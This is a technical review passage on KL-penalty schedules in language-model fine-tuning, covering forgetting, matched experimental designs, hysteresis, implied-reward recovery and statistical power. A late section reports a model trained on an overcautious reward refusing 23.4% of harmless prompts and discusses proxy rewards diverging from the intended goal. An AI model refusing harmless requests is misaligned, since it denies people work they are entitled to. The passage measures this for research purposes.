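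### Divergence and forgetting in language models

Fine-tuning a language model involves a sequence of at least two tasks, because the model has to keep what it learned in pretraining. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, improved performance on the new task but weakened older abilities. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new task with little forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

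They found that KL(π_0 ∥ π), the divergence of the fine-tuned model π from the original π_0, predicted forgetting across both methods. It is measured on prompts from the new task and requires no data from the old ones. In the language models it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes a figure of 96%, which comes from a toy problem in which a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and handwritten digits was trained further to tell odd digits from even ones.

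In the toy problem, the opposite direction of KL, which reinforcement-learning penalties use, accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting. The squared change in the weights, weighted by the Fisher matrix from the old task, accounted for only 58%. EWC penalizes this quantity, which in theory should track forgetting when changes are small. The low percentage suggests that fine-tuning moved the weights beyond the range where the quadratic approximation holds.

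An intervention in the toy problem gives better evidence than the correlations. Any even digit is a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many labellings are perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the one closest in KL to the original model and used it for supervised training. The resulting model forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so a small divergence mattered more than the training method.

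They also argue that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct policy closest to its starting point. They model training as a series of exact projections, but ordinary gradient training need not behave that way. In the three-response example from the second section, unpenalized softmax flow ends 0.51 nats from the reference, although a policy with full reward exists at 0.36 nats.

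If divergence from the original model drives forgetting, a schedule matters mainly through the total divergence it allows. But in *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also compared GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0. Both settings gave similar gains and similarly little forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. They kept β constant within each run, so they did not test a schedule, but one would have had little forgetting to prevent in most of these runs.

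Supervised fine-tuning leaves more forgetting to prevent than GRPO does. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning raised its puzzle accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by 0.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. When they had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained them on the correct ones, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting, even without a penalty pulling them toward the original model.

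## How to detect an effect of the schedule

Most comparisons described so far changed something besides the schedule, such as the total amount of pull or the learning rate. A convincing test holds those quantities fixed, or at least measures them.

### What else differs between runs

The final strength and the final reference are easy to control because the experimenter sets both. The final divergence results from training, so the experimenter can measure it but not set it directly.

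The total pull over training is the sum, over all steps, of the learning rate times β. At a constant learning rate, a β that rises linearly from zero to b applies half the total pull of a constant b. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the same steps, the rising β applies a third of the total pull of a constant b. A schedule that seems to help because of its timing may therefore help because it applies less total pull.

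A penalty can slow early training, so a useful control is a run without the schedule, with the learning rate set so that early updates are the same size as in the scheduled run. The ReToolSQL experiment had no such control. All runs should also take the same number of steps, because stopping each run when its validation loss levels off can give different schedules different amounts of training.

Tuning one method more than another can make it look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose every setting of both methods has the same true score, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of three runs scores 0.85 points above the true value and the best of ten scores 1.54 above, so the method with ten trials appears 0.7 points better. GIFT's leading coverage schedule, for instance, was the best of seven. To remove this bias, researchers can give every schedule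 the same number of trials and rerun the chosen settings with new random seeds.

### A set of matched runs

The following design divides training into three phases of equal length, with a constant learning rate. The usual penalty strength is b, and the last column gives the total pull in units of b times the length of one phase.

| Run | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
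| Constant | b | b | b | 3 |
| Early pulse | 2b | 0 | b | 3 |
| Late pulse | 0 | 2b | b | 3 |
| Late onset | 0 | b | b | 2 |
| Never on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early window | b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Late window | 0 | b | 0 | 1 |

The constant, early-pulse and late-pulse runs have the same final strength and total pull, so timing is the only planned difference between them. The two window runs test whether timing matters for a penalty that is later switched off, and comparing them with the never-on run shows whether such a penalty has any lasting effect. The late-onset run shows whether a penalty still works when it starts late, although its total pull is smaller than the constant run's. Golatkar and colleagues used such windows for weight decay, but their learning rate fell during training, so the early windows exerted more pull.

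Two schedules whose coefficients add up to the same total can still pull on the policy with different strength, because a KL penalty pulls harder on a policy that has moved further from the reference. It therefore helps to log the size of the penalty's gradient as well.

### Holding the final objective

Phase 3 has to last long enough for temporary differences to fade. The number of steps can be a misleading measure of its length if the learning rate is falling. Under a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the last fifth of the steps contributes only 1.3% of the learning rate summed over all steps, so the model can change very little. The learning rate should stay constant during phase 3, and any final reduction should be the same for every run.

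Plotting the difference between two schedules throughout the hold shows whether it is shrinking. If it decays exponentially toward a lasting value, three equally spaced measurements determine that value:

D_final = (D₁D₃ − D₂²) / (D₁ + D₃ − 2D₂)

Differences of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 points imply a lasting difference of 1.0. If the third were 1.33, the lasting difference would be about zero. The formula is very sensitive to noise, so it suits averages over many runs or a smooth measurement such as the loss.

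*Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) reports a negative result from a test of this kind. The researchers trained ten networks per condition to reconstruct flames from laser measurements. Some networks had a penalty strength of 10⁻⁸ throughout, while others started at 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁶ and switched to 10⁻⁸ halfway through training. After the switch, the networks quickly moved onto the path for 10⁻⁸ and headed for the same endpoint. The researchers conclude that training does not depend on the path, but they tested only one final strength, close to the best one, so lasting effects could still occur at other strengths.

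### Comparing at equal divergence

A schedule may help only by changing how far the model moves from the reference. To check this, researchers can train models with each schedule at several final strengths, plot gold reward against divergence, and compare the curves at the same divergence. Ackermann and colleagues did this for reference resets. This comparison should supplement the one at equal final objectives, because matching the divergence hides any effect the schedule has by changing the divergence.

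Two models at the same distance from the reference can also be very different. In the three-response example from the first section, the tilted reference at β = 1 gives response A a probability of 0.28 and lies 0.30 nats from the reference. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.94 and divides the rest in the reference's proportions is equally far away. A more direct test measures the KL divergence between the finished models. If the schedule matters, models trained on different schedules should differ more than models trained on the same schedule with different random seeds.

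### Sweeping β up and down

Another test is to raise β in small steps, starting each step from the model from the previous step, and then lower it through the same values. If the upward and downward sweeps give different models at the same β, training shows hysteresis.

The two sweeps differ somewhat even in a convex problem, because the model lags behind its moving optimum. In the quadratic example from the second section, with β near 1 and changing at speed v, the parameter lags by about v/8. The sweeps therefore differ by about v/4, and sweeping ten times more slowly cuts the difference tenfold. If the difference persists at slower and slower speeds, the model probably has more than one stable state. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) describes sweeps at different speeds, with 10, 100, 1,000 or more sampling steps at each value of an external field.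 The field acted on a trained model's samples, so these sweeps did not vary a training penalty.

A small network shows how lasting hysteresis can arise. Suppose each of three layers multiplies its input by the same weight w, and the correct overall multiplier is 0.8. With weight decay, the loss is

loss = ½(w³ − 0.8)² + (3/2)βw²

Its slope is zero at w = 0 and wherever w(0.8 − w³) = β. For positive w, the left side never exceeds 0.351, so if β is larger than that, the slope is zero only at w = 0.

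| β | w³, upward sweep | w³, downward sweep | State with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | Trained |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 | Trained |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0 | Zero |
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 | Zero |
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 | Zero |

Without noise, the downward sweep never recovers, because w = 0 is a local minimum at every positive β. For small β, the barrier around this minimum is about 0.78β³ high, so halving β makes it eight times lower and easier for noise to cross. A network with two layers has no such barrier, and its solution is w² = 0.8 − β in both sweeps, up to β = 0.8. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) derives the same contrast for linear networks with many inputs and outputs. With one hidden layer, features disappear gradually as β rises. With more hidden layers, they disappear in jumps, one jump for each independent direction in the data.

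A model can take a very long time to escape. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters on data with two features. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs. At the same β, a network that started from weights trained at a higher β had only one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then suddenly learned the other. A network that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs. (The exact value of the shared β is uncertain because the text gives 0.32 and a figure caption gives 0.03.) If β had been held for only 1,000 epochs, training would have looked settled and the schedule would have seemed to have a large, permanent effect.

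The learning rate strongly affects this delay. In the tests, the logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore squares the factor by which the barrier slows escape. If the learning rate falls during the hold, a model that would otherwise have escaped can remain trapped.

In an earlier experiment with small nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, compared sweeping β upward with training a new network at each β. The networks in the sweep stayed accurate at higher strengths than the new networks did. Near the threshold, some new networks learned the task and others collapsed, so an average over them would not have described either group.

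All these sweeps concern penalties on weights. For a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the softmax example in the second section predicts slow recovery instead of separate minima. If β falls close to zero and then rises again, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses should take a long time to return to its value under the reference distribution. A sweep could test this by tracking that ratio.

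### Estimating the penalty from the leftover gradient

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate which penalty would make a finished model optimal. At an optimum of loss plus penalty, the two gradients cancel:

−∇L(θ) = Σ λ_k ∇R_k(θ)

Here L is the task loss, the R_k are candidate penalties and the λ_k are their unknown strengths. Every network parameter supplies one equation, so the strengths come from a linear regression. With a single penalty, the solution is

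λ = −(∇L · ∇R) / ‖∇R‖²

The fit measure is the share of the squared loss gradient that the penalty explains:

R²_grad = 1 − ‖∇L + λ∇R‖² / ‖∇L‖²

A value of 1 means the penalty's gradient exactly cancels the loss gradient, and 0 means it cancels none of the loss gradient. For a single penalty, R²_grad is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on networks trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. It recovered intermediate strengths accurately, but was less accurate for very small or very large ones. They also used it to confirm a theory of early stopping in linear regression. In this theory, stopping after t steps of size η acts like a quadratic penalty of strength s/((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1) in a direction where the loss has curvature s. With s = 1 and η = 0.01, the strength is 0.58 after 100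 steps and 0.007 after 500.

One can test an estimated penalty by removing the training technique under study, adding the penalty to the loss and retraining. For early stopping, this reproduced the original weights, even with a simplified penalty that differed from the theoretical one. Successful retraining therefore does not prove that the estimated penalty is the true one.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Retraining with an estimated penalty on the squared weights in its place did not reproduce its effect on test accuracy. In ten matched sets of image classifiers, median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.86% without it and 97.85% with the penalty instead. The penalty also explained little of the leftover gradient.

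The method also fails when candidate penalties are collinear, meaning that their gradients point in nearly the same direction. The regression then determines their combined effect but not their separate strengths. If the cosine between two gradients is 0.99, the variance of each estimate is about 50 times larger than if they were perpendicular. Forward and reverse KL penalties would have this problem close to the reference, where they nearly coincide.

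### A proposed version for KL penalties

Rudoler and colleagues did not test KL penalties, so the following adaptation is a proposal. Let g_r be the gradient of a policy's average reward and g_KL the gradient of its KL divergence from the reference. At an optimum of the penalized objective, g_r = β g_KL. The effective strength and its fit are therefore

β_eff = (g_r · g_KL) / ‖g_KL‖²

R² = (g_r · g_KL)² / ( ‖g_r‖² ‖g_KL‖² )

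The first section described a policy with probabilities 0.17, 0.35 and 0.48, whose training ended shortly after β dropped from 1 to 0.5. With the three logits as parameters, the formulas give β_eff = 0.71 and an R² of almost exactly 1. This agrees with the strength of 0.7 found in that section from the tilted reference. For the collapsing policy in the second section, R² is about 0.80 when the ratio between the rewarded responses is 21 and about 0.55 when it reaches 51. Both values are low, so no strength of KL penalty explains that policy.

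In a language model, both gradients would have to be estimated from sampled responses, using a KL estimator whose gradient is correct. Noise in the estimate of g_KL would inflate ‖g_KL‖² and bias β_eff toward zero. Replacing ‖g_KL‖² with the dot product of two estimates of g_KL from independent batches would avoid this bias, and g_r should also be estimated from a separate batch. If training included weight decay, the regression would have to include it as another candidate penalty.

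The method would detect a run that has not yet adjusted to its final β. It could not distinguish two runs that had settled at different optima of the same objective, because it would recover the final β with a perfect fit from both. Detecting that kind of schedule effect requires comparing the models' behaviour.

### Recovering the implied reward

When both the finished model and its reference are available, one can compare the model's implied rewards with the training rewards. The implied reward is β log(π/π_ref), as in direct preference optimization. If the policy has reached the optimum of its final objective, two responses to the same prompt differ by the same amount in implied reward as in training reward. For the policy with probabilities 0.17, 0.35 and 0.48 and a final β of 0.5, neighbouring responses differ by 0.71 in implied reward instead of 1. A uniform shrinkage like this suggests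 incomplete training.

A sharper test is to compare responses with equal training rewards, which at the optimum should have equal log-ratios to the reference, whatever the value of β. In the collapsing policy, one of two equally rewarded responses is 21 times as likely as the other instead of 6 times, so their log-ratios differ by ln(21/6), or about 1.25. If such gaps are consistently larger under one schedule after a long hold, the schedule has had a lasting effect.

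If β changed during direct preference optimization, the experimenter can use held-out preferences to decide how to scale the finished model's log-ratios. With those log-ratios fixed, the experimenter chooses the β that best predicts people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but it cannot tell some rewards apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prove that a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value determines the reward up to two kinds of change.

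Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. In text generation with γ = 1 and Φ zero at the end, these terms add up to −Φ(prompt), which is constant for each prompt. We can therefore recover a response's total reward up to that constant, but not how the reward is divided among tokens. The other change moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. It has no effect in text generation because each token determines the next state.

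*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can take any value on outcomes the optimal policy never produces. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume the regularization strength is known. If it is not, the scale of the reward is undetermined too. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cao et al. also found that optimal policies from two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. This helps little with ordinary text generation, because adding a token always changes the state in the same way.

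### Reward recovery from language models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover rewards from small Pythia models trained to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters and 89% for one with 410 million. However, the researchers recovered the rewards by training on comments already labelled toxic or non-toxic, so these figures do not show how much the models' own behaviour revealed. They also compared eight rewards recovered from the smaller model. All eight classified text about equally well, but some mostly punished toxic text while others mostly rewarded harmless text.

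Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models and then tried to recover each reward from samples. Their method learns to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. These correlations don't depend on scale, so they don't show whether the method recovered β.

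Beigi and colleagues also retrained the original model on the recovered rewards. In one comparison, the retrained model had a true reward of 4.41, close to the 4.55 of the target model they were trying to reproduce and far above the original model's 2.15. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers 48.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But the retrained model's divergence from the target was still 0.024, about half the original model's 0.046. A method with errors of this size could easily miss a small schedule effect. Recovering rewards from several runs of the same schedule would show how large a difference between schedules must be to exceed the variation between runs.

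*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single reward. A wide distribution indicates that many rewards fit the behaviour, and the estimate is less reliable on prompts where uncertainty is high. If the distributions for two schedules overlap heavily, the data do not show that the implied rewards differ. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, so a narrow distribution can still be wrong if the true reward has another form.

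### Prompts where the proxy and the goal disagree

Two models can earn the same training reward for different reasons. A held-out gold reward can reveal this, as long as nobody uses it to choose checkpoints or settings. Researchers who need a better score for those choices should keep a separate one for the final comparison.

The most informative prompts are those on which the proxy and the intended goal favour different answers. If the proxy tends to reward length, these could be questions whose best answer is short. If it rewards caution, they could be harmless requests that contain alarming words. Prompts unlike the training data are especially useful because the final objective constrains behaviour on them only indirectly, so the path of training can affect that behaviour more.

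Such tests can detect the effect of a penalty. In results from Beigi and colleagues, a model trained with PPO on an overcautious reward refused 23.4% of harmless prompts, and a KL penalty lowered this to 18.2%. Correct refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 89.8% to 88.2%, so a test needs both kinds of prompt. Each schedule should be tested on the same large set of prompts. With 500 prompts and a refusal rate near 20%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 5 points from sampling alone.

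### How many runs are needed

More prompts reduce the error in measuring each model, but only more training runs show how much models vary under the same schedule. Suppose each schedule has n runs, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s. A two-sided t-test at the 5% level detects a difference only if it exceeds

t × s × √(2/n)

where t is the critical value for 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. With five runs per schedule and s = 1 point, t is 2.31, and the threshold is 2.31 × 0.63 = 1.46 points. A difference below about 1.5 points is therefore indistinguishable from chance. If the true difference is exactly 1.46 points, the test still misses it about half the time.

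| Runs per schedule | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, it suggests about 100 runs per method if the difference is half a standard deviation, 20 if it is one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 if it is two.

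Experimenters should fix the number of runs in advance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example in which two algorithms did not differ significantly with five runs each but did with ten. An experimenter who tests after five runs, adds five more and tests again has about an 8% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Comparing several schedules with the same baseline also calls for a higher threshold, which rises from about 1.5 to 1.9 points for three comparisons with five runs each.

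Pairing runs can reduce the noise. The two runs in each pair start from the same checkpoint and see the data in the same order, and the test uses the difference between their scores. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, five pairs are enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable difference rises to 1.2 points, so the benefit of pairing depends on how quickly the two runs diverge.

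A permutation test is safer than a t-test when outcomes split into two groups, as they did near the threshold in Ersoy and Wiesner's networks. The test reassigns the schedule labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference between schedules is at least as large as the observed one. Six runs, three per schedule, can be labeled in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 10%. With five runs per schedule there are 252 ways, which lowers the minimum to 0.8%. The same test works for the KL divergences between finished models.

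A schedule may still have an effect when a test finds no significant difference. In the ControlVAE test on face photographs, the controlled and constant-β models had almost identical FID scores over three seeds. Given the standard deviations of the scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.6 in either direction. An effect much larger than 0.6 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.
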